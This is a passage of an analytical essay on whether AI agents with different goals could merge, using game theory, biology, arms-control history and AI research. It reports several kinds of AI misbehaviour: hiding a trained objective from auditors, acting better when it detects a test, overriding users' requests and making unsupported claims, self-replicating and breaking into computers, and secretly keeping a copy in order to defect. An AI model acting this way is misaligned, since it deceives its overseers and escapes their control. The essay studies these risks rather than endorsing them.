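Suppose B can trust A with a task. If A does it, both gain 1. If A cheats, A gains 1.5 and B loses 1, so A would cheat if it had no stake in B. With a stake of 0.5, A counts B's gains and losses at half the weight of its own. Honesty is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 to A and cheating only 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so A would be honest. Now suppose A can first offer B a gift, by which A loses 2 and B gains 2. With a stake of 0.5, A values B's gain at 1 and the trust that follows at 1.5, for a total of 2.5, so the gift is worth giving. Without a stake, A would give up 2 for a chance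 to gain 1.5. B can therefore trust anyone who gives the gift.

Barclay and colleagues think this may explain why Martu women in Australia's Western Desert give away so much of the meat from their hunts. The best hunters give away the largest share of their catch, and generous hunters tend to pair up with one another.

*Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) shows with another model that A's stake also falls if A can easily replace B. Suppose a partnership is worth 10 to A if B survives, and A can raise B's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. If A could find no other partner, this help would be worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to A. If A had a 75 percent chance of finding an equally good replacement, it would be worth only a quarter of that, or 0.5. The model assumes that nobody sees A help. When others are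 watching, the chance to change partners usually makes helping more worthwhile, because A may need those others later.

Shared fate is usually stronger where leaving is difficult. An alga with one nitroplast benefits more from keeping it healthy than a soybean does from looking after any one of its nodules. But Aktipis and colleagues ask whether partners who cannot leave become so easy to exploit that cooperation breaks down. This seems most likely where only one side is trapped. If B depends on A but A can replace B, B has a large stake in A's welfare while A has little stake in B's.

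### How reliable a check must be

B may still be able to rely on A when A has no stake in B at all, provided B can check that A's promise is binding. Suppose B gains 4 by relying on A if A is bound, and loses 10 if A is not. If the check is right with probability *q*, relying on it pays when

4*q* > 10(1 − *q*)

so *q* must exceed 10/14, or about 0.71. If B stood to lose 1,000 instead of 10, *q* would have to exceed 1,000/1,004, or about 0.996. A merger of AI agents is more like the second case, because an agent that hands over everything it controls may have no way to recover from a mistake.

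Here *q* is the chance that A is bound, given that A has passed the check. It can be much lower than the accuracy of the check. Suppose a check gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time, and only 100 of 1,000 possible partners are bound. Of those 100, 99 pass, but so do 9 of the 900 that aren't bound. A partner that passes is therefore bound with probability 99/108, or about 0.92. That is high enough if B could lose 10, but not if B could lose 1,000.

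The formula also assumes that a partner who isn't bound will always defect. Suppose instead that shared interests would keep such a partner honest nine times out of ten. With 1,000 to lose, B would then need a *q* of only about 0.96, so it could accept ten times the chance of error. Shared fate and verified commitment can partly substitute for each other.

### Seeing, binding and enforcing

A commitment from A to B is verified only if B can see what A is like now, something binds what A does later, and something enforces that bond if A tries to break it. A borrower might show a bank honest accounts and sign a contract, but the bank could still lose its money in a country without working courts.

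Fearon's two main explanations for war show the difference between seeing and binding. The first, private information, is a problem of seeing. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much more than Russia's about how well the Japanese army could fight. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan could not change this by announcing that its army was good, because Russia had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win, so a side can harm itself by revealing what it can do.

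More information can also create conflict. When a queen bee has mated with several males, her workers would favour full sisters over half-sisters as future queens if they could tell them apart. Bourke notes that they can't do so reliably, which prevents this conflict.

Commitment problems remain even when the parties have full information. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Each knows what the other wants, but without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of future dealings often helps in trade, but it doesn't help here because a dead victim cannot retaliate.

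The same problem can arise between states when attacking first gives a large advantage. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it. If whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.75, attacking is worth 0.75 × 100 − 20 = $55 to either player. Each will keep the peace only for at least $55, and $100 isn't enough for both. If the probability were 0.6, attacking would be worth $40, and any split that gave each player at least $40 would hold. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every peaceful split, even in 1914. Smaller advantages can still make war more likely by narrowing the range of splits that would hold.

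A concession can create a commitment problem if it makes the other side stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked. Fearon thinks both sides would have preferred to avoid the war, and that Stalin's inability to commit to making no further demands may have helped cause it.

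A state can sometimes solve this problem by limiting its power instead of making a promise. Fearon points out that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength, because its rival then has less reason to attack while it still can. European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make gains too, and sometimes did.

### Programs that read one another

Computer programs can commit to actions that depend on each other's text. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers two computer owners, each deciding whether to let others use some of their disk space. Suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that owner gets 0 and the other gets 4. In this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, each owner does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1.

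Tennenholtz lets each owner submit a program that can read the other's program before it chooses. One such program shares only if the two texts are identical. If both owners submit it, both get 3. An owner who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other's program won't share. Neither can gain by changing programs, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a *program equilibrium*.

With more players, each program checks all the others. If one player's program differs, the rest keep that player's payoff as low as they can. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can support any outcome in which every player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Those outcomes include the one in which both owners refuse to share, so being able to read each other's programs makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

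Comparing texts is also fragile. Two programs that always act the same way won't cooperate if one contains an extra space. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that usually simulates the other program and copies what it does. With some small probability it just cooperates, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies such programs more generally. Because they respond to behaviour instead of wording, they respond in the same way to any two programs that act the same.

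Reading a program may still not reveal everything its owner knows. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information. A player's commitment device can make both the player's actions and what the player discloses depend on the other players' devices. This matters when one player needs another's private information to cooperate well.

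In Tennenholtz's model, each program reads the others exactly as they will run, and owners cannot replace their programs after submitting them. The model therefore assumes away much of the difficulty of seeing what another agent will do and binding it to do so. Tennenholtz also notes that the computer only works out which action each program selects and need not carry it out. Enforcement, such as making sure that the disk space becomes available, is left to something outside the model.

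Courts often enforce human agreements. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a pair of conditional commitments, in which each party agrees to honour the contract if the other does. It also mentions sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. Such promises can keep prices at the monopoly level, since a seller who cuts its price wins no customers from the others. Commitments can thus benefit the parties at the expense of outsiders, here the customers.

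### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They had some shared fate because both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but they were still rivals, so the treaty relied heavily on inspection.

Earlier arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had relied almost entirely on satellites and other remote monitoring. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), as published by the Arms Control Association, also let each side inspect listed sites in the other's territory for 13 years. Each could make up to 20 visits a year at first, then 15, then 10, for a total of 185. Inspectors also continuously monitored the gates of one factory in each country.

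The inspections worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, which had been NATO's main worry. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) records that the leaders of the American and Soviet inspection teams signed the report together when the last SS-20s were destroyed in May 1991.

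Destroying a missile is a stronger commitment than promising not to use it, but either country could build new ones. The inspections ended in 2001. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun to develop a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. By the American account, Russia first tested it well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at less than 500 km. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

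Russia denied this and said that the missile had flown less than 480 km at its maximum range. In January 2019 it put the missile's canister on display. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could tell from a canister on the ground how far the missile would fly. The inspectors of the 1980s mostly had to count missiles of known types, which is much easier than working out what a new one can do.

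The treaty set up a commission that could discuss complaints but could not punish anyone. Either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Better inspections might have settled the argument about range, but both countries would still have been free to leave.

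### Has either ground been enough alone?

The table sorts some of the earlier cases by how much shared fate and verified commitment they had. The ratings are rough, particularly for the states and firms, whose members often had different interests.

| Union | Shared fate | Verified commitment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of one body | Complete at first; mutations weaken it | None | Lasts for life, with defences against cancer |
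| Host cell and mitochondria | Strong, except that males don't pass mitochondria on | None, but lost genes prevent exit | Has lasted over 1.5 billion years |
| Genes in one nucleus | Strong while meiosis is fair | None | Lasts, though some drivers persist |
| Legumes and rhizobia | Partial | None, but plants penalize idle nodules | 60 million years without merging |
| England and Scotland | Partial | Written promises, no outside enforcer | One state since 1707 |
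| Spain and Portugal | Partial, and weaker after 1621 | Written promises, no outside enforcer | Portugal rebelled in 1640 |
| American states | Partial, with a deep division over slavery | Written constitution, no outside enforcer | Eleven states seceded and lost a war |
| General Motors and Fisher Body | Partial | Courts could enforce the sale, but couldn't make the brothers stay | Merger lasted, despite the hold-up of 1934 |
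| Daimler and Chrysler | Partial | A promise of equality that nobody could check | Daimler sold most of Chrysler in 2007 |

Shared fate came closest to being enough by itself to sustain a union in the first multicellular bodies, whose cells had divided too few times for harmful mutations to matter. Larger bodies also needed defences against these mutations. Partly shared fate has worked much less well. Spain and Portugal, for example, both wanted to protect their trade and colonies but still quarrelled over who should pay for the war with the Dutch.

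These unions are weak evidence about whether verified commitment alone would be enough for a merger, because none of them had it in full. The Scots could read the treaty of 1707 but could not inspect the intentions of future English politicians. General Motors' long partnership with its frame supplier, A. O. Smith, may be better evidence, since courts could enforce their contract. But the two firms never merged, and both presumably profited from continuing, so the contract wasn't the only thing that kept them together.

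Some unions lasted without much shared fate or verified commitment because leaving had become too difficult. Scotland no longer had a parliament that could vote to leave, and mitochondria could not live outside their cells. An obstacle to leaving can also create shared fate, because a part that cannot live alone can prosper only if the whole does. The strong shared fate of an old union may therefore be a result of the merger rather than the reason for it.

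## Why merging might be easier for AI agents than for cells, states or firms

An AI agent is a program, so others can in principle read, copy and rebuild it, which nobody could do with the Scottish Parliament or Chrysler's managers. Most arguments that AI agents would merge more easily start from this difference.

### Reading another agent's goals

An agent could let a possible partner inspect its code and memory. No English minister could give the Scots that kind of access to his own mind in 1707. But the partner would still have to work out the agent's goals from what it found. Most current AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights gradually, and no programmer writes down the resulting goals.

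In reply to a comment on Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that two AIs could merge without writing out their utility functions. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode those functions, then build an agent that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some AIs had goals too entangled with the rest of their networks to isolate, Dai expected AIs with separable goals to merge and outcompete them. This would happen only if having separable goals doesn't make an AI much less capable, which nobody has shown.

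Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have had some success in finding models' goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the biases of the systems that score AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Later that year, Anthropic built an AI agent to carry out such investigations. It identified the planted problem in 13 percent of its attempts, or 42 percent when it could pool findings from many of them.

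Interpretability can also help when a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when they suppressed its internal signals that a situation was artificial.

These methods can show that a model has a particular goal, but they can't yet show that it has no others, which a partner in a merger would need to know. In the auditing experiment, the researchers had planted one goal, so they could tell whether an audit had found it. A partner would have no known answer to check against, and it might need to be more than 99 percent sure before handing over everything it controlled.

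The other agent may also show a harmless program and run a different one. Even an honest agent has a reason to withhold its code, because a rival could search it for weaknesses, much as Russia could have used Japan's war plans in 1904. Another commenter on Dai's post objected that very capable AIs should be as good at cheating as at cooperating. Dai answered that they should also be better at catching cheats. Both are probably right, so a lot depends on whether cheating or detection improves faster, and there is no general reason to expect that detection will.

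### Building a successor together

In the original proposal, the parties build a successor because Dai thought a new AI would be easier to check than an existing one. They would agree on a design, build it where both can watch, and gradually move their resources to it. Either could stop if the other departed from the plan.

The builders of an AI choose what to train it on, so they have much more influence over its goals than rulers had over those of their subjects. Philip II could promise that only Portuguese would hold office in Portugal, but he couldn't make the nobles in Lisbon want the union with Spain.

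One commenter pointed out that people already produce joint successors by having children, and that noble families arranged marriages partly to avoid damaging conflicts. James VI of Scotland, who descended from both the Stuarts and the Tudors, is a good example. Dai replied that people usually hand over their property as late as they can, while merging AIs would do so as soon as possible, so coordination is probably not the main reason people have children. Parents also have far less control over what their children want than merging AIs would have over what their successor wants.

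The auditing experiment gives some support to Dai's view that new AIs are easier to check. The successful teams had the training data, which included documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit. Two agents that trained a successor together would both have all of its training data.

However, merging agents that have the training data might still not understand its effects. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the lists. The share of the time that the second model named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12 percent to more than 60 percent, although the lists contained only numbers. An agent that supplied training data could therefore push the successor toward its own goals without its partner noticing.

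The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different starting models. A cautious partner could therefore insist on a successor that neither side's data would influence in this way. That might mean training the successor from scratch, which would make the merger slower and more expensive but still possible.

### Averaging weights is not merging goals

Engineers already merge AI models in a different sense, by averaging their weights. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues popularized the technique in *Model Soups* (2022). They took many copies of one model, trained each further with different settings, and averaged the resulting weights. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single copy.

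Averaging the weights of two networks need not produce a compromise between their behaviors. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 1 and 4, it multiplies the input by 4, and with weights of 4 and 1 it does the same. Averaging the two networks gives weights of 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply the input by 6.25. Copies of one model mostly avoid this problem because further training usually moves their weights only slightly from a common starting point.

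*Rewarded Soups* (2023), by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, comes closer to a value handshake. They trained copies of one model to score well on different measures, such as two kinds of human preference, and then averaged the copies' weights in various proportions. The averaged models did nearly as well as a single model trained on a mixture of the measures. So weight averaging can mix trained preferences, at least between closely related models. But an engineer chose the proportions, and the models had no resources to hand over and no reason to distrust one another. Two agents from different companies, with different network designs, couldn't average their weights, though they could still build a successor.

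### Copies in place of officials

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked why the ancient Egyptians don't rule the world, since an empire can use the wealth of conquered land to raise more troops and conquer more land. Millidge's answer was that the pharaoh had to rely on generals, who might try to take the throne, and officials, who might keep the taxes. An AI ruler could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge thinks that without these problems, minds might become larger than today's by as much as animals are larger than bacteria.

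*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, applies the same idea to companies. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive, and a central AI could absorb what all the copies learned. Dai had already concluded in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that a country that put its whole economy under one AI might outcompete any that refused to.

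All three describe copies that share their goals from the start. Biologists would call a union of such copies fraternal, like that of the cells in one body, whereas a value handshake would be egalitarian. The argument therefore shows how large a single agent might grow, but it is little evidence of whether agents with different goals would join. It does support one part of Dai's case for merging. A merged agent could fill every post with copies of itself, so the agency costs that trouble merged firms might stay low after the handover.

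Some agency costs would remain outside the firm. Patel expects the conflict between managers and shareholders to get worse, because AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know no more than they do now. Patel also doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses in a market help correct them.

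Millidge argues in *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) that better communication between AIs doesn't necessarily favour merging, because, like the telephone in Coase's footnote, it would help them deal with outsiders as well as insiders. Most of the cost of using an outside contractor comes from explaining the job, checking the result and renegotiating when plans change. Millidge thinks collaborators need to care about the work itself in tasks such as original research, where nobody can specify a good result in advance.

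Millidge thinks that if both kinds of cost fell to almost nothing, the question would lose much of its meaning, because a crowd of specialized agents that coordinated perfectly would be hard to tell apart from a single large one. Agents might still stay separate, for example because the more common one type of mind became, the more others would gain by exploiting its weaknesses. Millidge doubts that very powerful minds would have such weaknesses for long, but admits that this may be a failure of imagination. Distance sets a firmer limit on the size of a single mind. A mind that could wait minutes or hours for its own signals might extend over much of the solar system, but messages to the nearest star take more than four years.

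### Dai and Hanson on shared values

Robin Hanson commented on Dai's 2019 post that it seemed "implausible on its face" that AI would be vastly better at coordination, though he was open to argument. Looking for the source of the disagreement, Dai found an earlier remark by Hanson that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai asked what the other obstacles were, since most coordination costs seemed to come from differences in values. Dai's example was large companies, where people shirk, fight over status and create red tape to protect themselves.

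Dai also argued more generally that AI designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution has, and that some of those minds must be better at coordinating than humans are. Designers would probably look for them, because coordination is a competitive advantage.

*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* suggests an answer to Dai's question. Doily makers know that somebody wants to buy their doilies, but they still have to find the buyers. Giving both sides the same values wouldn't help, because both already want the sale. The essay also argues that cheap long-distance communication has made such problems more common, because people now try to coordinate with far more strangers.

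In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents that ran the same model and shared a goal. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces still needed a proof. Hanson was right that agents with the same goal can coordinate badly, but these agents overcame the problem with better record-keeping, which is much easier to supply than shared values.

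Agents that answer to different people have more trouble. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear response. They struggle when they have to deal with one another as lasting peers with separate goals and no hierarchy.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday tasks in which several users share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped with the computing budget. Preventing agents from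 ordering before they had read their messages helped with the food orders.

These results count against the idea that today's agents coordinate easily, but they also show what a merger might gain, because a single agent that knows everyone's wishes has nobody to negotiate with. The experiment began with that agent already in place, so it doesn't show how rivals would come to trust one. The findings about behaviour are less certain than those about outcomes. *Worse Together* scored the outcomes mechanically but relied on Claude models to judge whether agents had made things up or acted without consent, and the researchers did not check those judgments against people's.

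### Designing the terms in advance

Natural selection can't select for traits that are harmful now but useful later, or for protection against selfish genes that haven't yet appeared. AI agents that can plan could concede a wasteful conflict immediately, or agree on safeguards before anyone has cheated.

States and firms can plan too, so planning would give AI agents an advantage only if they did it much better. Better forecasts of demand might have helped General Motors and Fisher Body write their contract. But no forecast covers everything, and the negotiators of the 1707 union between England and Scotland would have struggled to list every law a British Parliament might pass.

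Planning also creates a problem that cells don't have, because parties that can foresee the benefits of a deal can haggle over them. In the earlier example, the paperclip and thumbtack agents have 100 iron and 100 brass deposits between them. If the paperclip agent would now win a war 90 percent of the time, and the winner could make 400 tons of its product, war is worth 360 tons on average to the paperclip agent and 40 to the thumbtack agent, before counting the damage.

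A simple weighted sum doesn't give them a good deal. If the paperclip agent's weight is between 25 and 75 percent, the merged agent makes 300 tons of each product, and the paperclip agent would rather fight unless war is very destructive. If its weight is above 75 percent, the merged agent makes no thumbtacks. At exactly 75 percent, the merged agent values brass equally for either use, so the two parties can add a rule for dividing it. The table shows some possible rules.

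| Brass deposits used for paperclips | Tons of paperclips | Tons of thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 360 | 120 |
| 73 | 373 | 81 |
| 86 | 386 | 42 |
| War, before damage | 360 | 40 |

Each of these rules leaves both agents at least as well off as a war would. The paperclip agent wants the third and the thumbtack agent wants the first, and they can't settle which to choose just by foreseeing the results. If each holds out for its favourite, they may still fight.

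In the discussion of the 2019 post, Dai thought that enforcing deals was usually a bigger obstacle than bargaining. Dai also suggested that AIs with access to their own utility functions could use a formal bargaining solution, a rule that picks one outcome based on both sides' utilities. This would help, but the agents would have to agree on one of the several rules economists have proposed. Each agent would also gain by misreporting its utilities, so the problem of inspection would remain.

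### Whether the ability to merge would arrive gradually

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that AIs will become better at coordinating than people are, but expects this to happen gradually. Current AIs can't merge in Dai's sense, and Barnett sees no reason to expect a sudden jump to near-perfect coordination. Power would concentrate in fewer AI agents only slowly, so people could notice the harm while it was still small and act against it. Barnett also expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans.

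Someone replied to Barnett that gradual progress doesn't stop sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as one agent. That is true, so Barnett's point is more about when mergers might happen than whether they would. Gradual progress can also be fast. The September proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took dozens of agents 11 days under a researcher's direction. By November, 1,000 agents had reproduced it in 28.7 hours without that direction. Martin notes that the November agents started with 47 results from the earlier proof, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but they also had to manage a much larger team.

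Barnett also disagrees with Dai's view that AIs able to merge would need no laws among themselves. Barnett argues that even the powerful usually do better by obeying the law than by fighting, and that a group whose members coordinate unusually well would not necessarily cause the legal system to collapse. This seems plausible while there are many such groups of similar strength, but it is less reassuring if they keep merging.

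A gradual improvement in checking could still cause a sudden change in behaviour. In the earlier example, where an agent stands to gain 4 or lose 1,000, relying on a partner is a bad bet if the agent is 99.5 percent sure of the partner and a good one if it is 99.7 percent sure. If many agents faced similar stakes, a small improvement in checking might make mergers worthwhile for all of them at about the same time. Barnett's gradual path is more likely if the stakes vary widely, or if agents can begin by pooling a small part of what they control.

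## Why merging might be harder or less lasting for AI agents

Two AI agents could inspect each other thoroughly and agree on a successor, but still build one that falls apart or serves only one of them. Many biological unions lasted because natural selection had improved their defences or because their parts could not live alone, and AI agents may have neither advantage. A merged agent might also refuse risks that both original agents would have taken, and it would have nobody to renegotiate with if the terms of the merger turned out badly.

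### One attempt instead of many

Animals evolved good defences against cancer because ancestors with slightly better defences left more descendants. Nobody had to understand which defences would work. The first AI agents to merge would have no such history of selection, and they would have only one attempt if they handed over everything they controlled.

The agents could partly make up for this by building many trial successors, testing each in a simulated world, and keeping only those that served both parties well. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems spread by themselves in an open environment. Agents that tested successors this way would be acting as breeders.

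Breeders can select only for what they can observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a successor makes a disastrous choice once in a million decisions, a trial of 10,000 decisions has about a 1 percent chance of revealing the flaw. Over a billion decisions, the successor would make about 1,000 such choices. Better methods for reading an agent's goals might reveal the flaw before it shows up in behaviour.

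### Do AI agents have descendants?

Selection could still improve merged agents later if they copied themselves and competed. That would require AI agents to form lineages, as cells and animals do.

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) imagine a union between people and AI in which AI coordinates people's memory and decisions, while people supply energy and reproduction. They compare this to the cell that acquired mitochondria but admit that the analogy is imperfect, because the cell joined two lineages that each reproduced independently, whereas people made AI.

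In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) uses the term *autogenic transition* for one that starts from within. Something a lineage has produced becomes part of what parents pass to their offspring, until the combination evolves as a unit. Today's AI doesn't meet this description. Companies retrain their models and keep the improvements, but the models don't reproduce independently, a condition Rainey calls "persistence without descent". This could change if AI systems began to copy themselves and evolve, or if every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents used.

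By this standard, a merger of two present-day AI agents would not be a major transition, because neither could reproduce independently before it. Vertical transmission and fair meiosis work by controlling who gets descendants, so they could not align the interests of agents that don't reproduce. But such agents also can't compete to reproduce, which removes one of the main sources of conflict in biology.

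Lineages might appear later, perhaps through firms. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but don't usually reproduce. If a company stored its routines and knowledge in a portable AI system, others could copy the system into new companies that resembled the first, and market competition could select among them. The founders of such a lineage might not stay in charge. In the union that produced the complex cell, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion and kept few of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position. The weaker founder of a merged AI could also end up there if the merged agent kept evolving.

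### Leaving by making a copy

Mitochondria can't leave their cells because they have lost most of their genes, but a program can leave by copying itself to another computer, even if the original stays.

A party has a much stronger incentive to defect if it can send a copy to do so while keeping its own place in the union. Suppose that place is worth 60 to it, and seizing everything would be worth 100. If it had to leave the union to try, and would lose everything if it failed, it would need a better than 60 percent chance of success. If it could send a copy and keep its place, it would gain 40 by succeeding and might lose only 5 by failing, so any chance above about 11 percent would be enough.

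The successor that Dai proposed in 2008 has no parts with separate goals, so no part of it should have a reason to leave. The danger is that one founder secretly keeps a copy of itself. The copy would need computers to run on, and the founders would have given theirs to the successor, but it might buy or steal access to others. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so.

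Agents could try to imitate gene loss. Before joining, each could delete abilities that the other has, so that neither could manage alone. This works only if no complete copy survives elsewhere, and proving that no copy exists is much harder than proving that one does.

Easy exit can sometimes help a union by making it safer for a weaker party to join, as a right to secede does in a federation.

### Mind cancer

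A merged agent might fill its posts with copies of itself, and some of those copies might stop serving it. Millidge called this "mind cancer" in the December 2025 talk that compared AI with ancient empires. A large mind made of many smaller ones would depend on their cooperation, and some of them might start reproducing for their own benefit. Aligning the parts with the whole would then serve the same purpose as a body's defences against cancer. Millidge described the idea as speculative and did not develop it far.

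Millidge also thought that divergence would limit how far a mind could spread. To settle another star system, an AI would have to send a successor, which would act alone for years between messages. If the AI expected the successor's values to drift too far, it would have no reason to send one.

Digital minds can be copied more reliably than cells, because a computer can compare each copy with the original and reject it if a single digit differs. Random copying errors should therefore be a minor problem. Agents that learn from experience will still diverge, and preventing them from learning would make them less useful. A merged agent could instead regularly restart its parts from a trusted version, much as each new animal develops from a single cell.

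The restarts would have to be frequent. If a faulty copy and its descendants doubled in number every hour, there could be almost 17 million of them after a day, given enough computers. A merged agent would probably also need to control who may make copies, and Müller and colleagues propose similar controls on replication for AI in general. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators first need measurable tests of when a system has become able to evolve.

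The trusted version might itself have aims that nobody intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not disclose. When they asked the trained model about other subjects, its answers sometimes included the claim that AIs should enslave people. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security class. Founders could see all of their successor's training data and still be surprised by the result, as with the model that acquired a preference for owls from lists of numbers.

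The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that deceptive behaviour in language models reveals real aims. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that a deceptive animal or gene gains something by deceiving, whereas nothing about a language model's future depends on whether it deceives anyone. In his view, the model appears to deceive because it learned from people's writing. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the behaviour came from evolution or from training.

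Whether a part is "really" deceptive matters little to a merger if the part sabotages the whole. But Boudry's argument is relevant to whether the sabotage would spread. A tumour grows because its cells multiply, but a misbehaving program that nobody copies is more like a single faulty cell.

Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still control which AI systems get copied. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own code, selects versions mainly by their scores on coding tests that people chose. In Boudry's view, AI is domesticated and will not evolve selfishness unless it "goes feral" and reproduces without supervision. Müller and colleagues object that AI developers breed for intelligence, which affects how easily AI can be controlled, unlike the traits farmers breed for, such as milk. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed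 people without becoming harder to control. That is true, but chess programs can't act outside the game, for example by renting a server.

Programs that copy themselves freely can evolve defectors quickly. In Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs competed for memory and processing time. Ray had not designed the strategies that evolved. Some programs soon lost the instructions for copying themselves and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved to exploit these parasites.

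### Minds that gather and separate

Millidge also considered a future in which AI minds never merge permanently. They might come together for some purpose, act as one large mind, and then separate, as slime mould cells do.

Such temporary unions would avoid the danger of an irreversible handover and let an agent belong to several unions at once, which a cell can't do. But they would be vulnerable to the kind of cheating that evolved in slime moulds when researchers kept mixing their spores. An agent could take more than its share from one group and then join another.

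Unlike amoebae, AI agents could remember who had cheated them, and Millidge lists memory and reputation among the conditions for cooperation. Reputation works less well if a cheat can return as a copy under a new name. Agents would therefore need a way to tell which copies share a history, or to make newcomers earn trust before they can do much harm.

### The locked safe

Separate agents can act on different opinions, but Dai (2008) showed in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that a merged agent might not. In Dai's example, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is.

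Acting alone, each AI expects to gain 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from a guess and gives up 2 to make it, so each tries. If they merge and average their beliefs, the new agent gives each combination a 45 percent chance. It then expects to gain 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from a guess, which is less than 2, so it doesn't try to open the safe. The two AIs can foresee this and would refuse to merge. The table adds two variations on Dai's example.

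| Situation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each AI alone | 2.7 | 2 | Try |
| Merged, one guess | 1.35 | 2 | Don't try |
| Merged, with a second guess if the first fails | 2.7 | 3.1 | Don't try |
| Merged, one guess, and both goals benefit from the contents | 2.7 | 2 | Try |

The merged agent may be right not to guess. The two combinations can't both be correct, so if only the AI that opens the safe gets the contents, two separate guesses cost 4 in total and win at most 3. Both AIs favour guessing, but for incompatible reasons, which economists call "spurious unanimity". *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) argues that a group need not respect such agreements. The case for guessing is stronger when both AIs can use what they find, as with a scientific discovery. The merged agent then counts the contents as worth 3 to each AI, and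 even the averaged belief justifies a guess.

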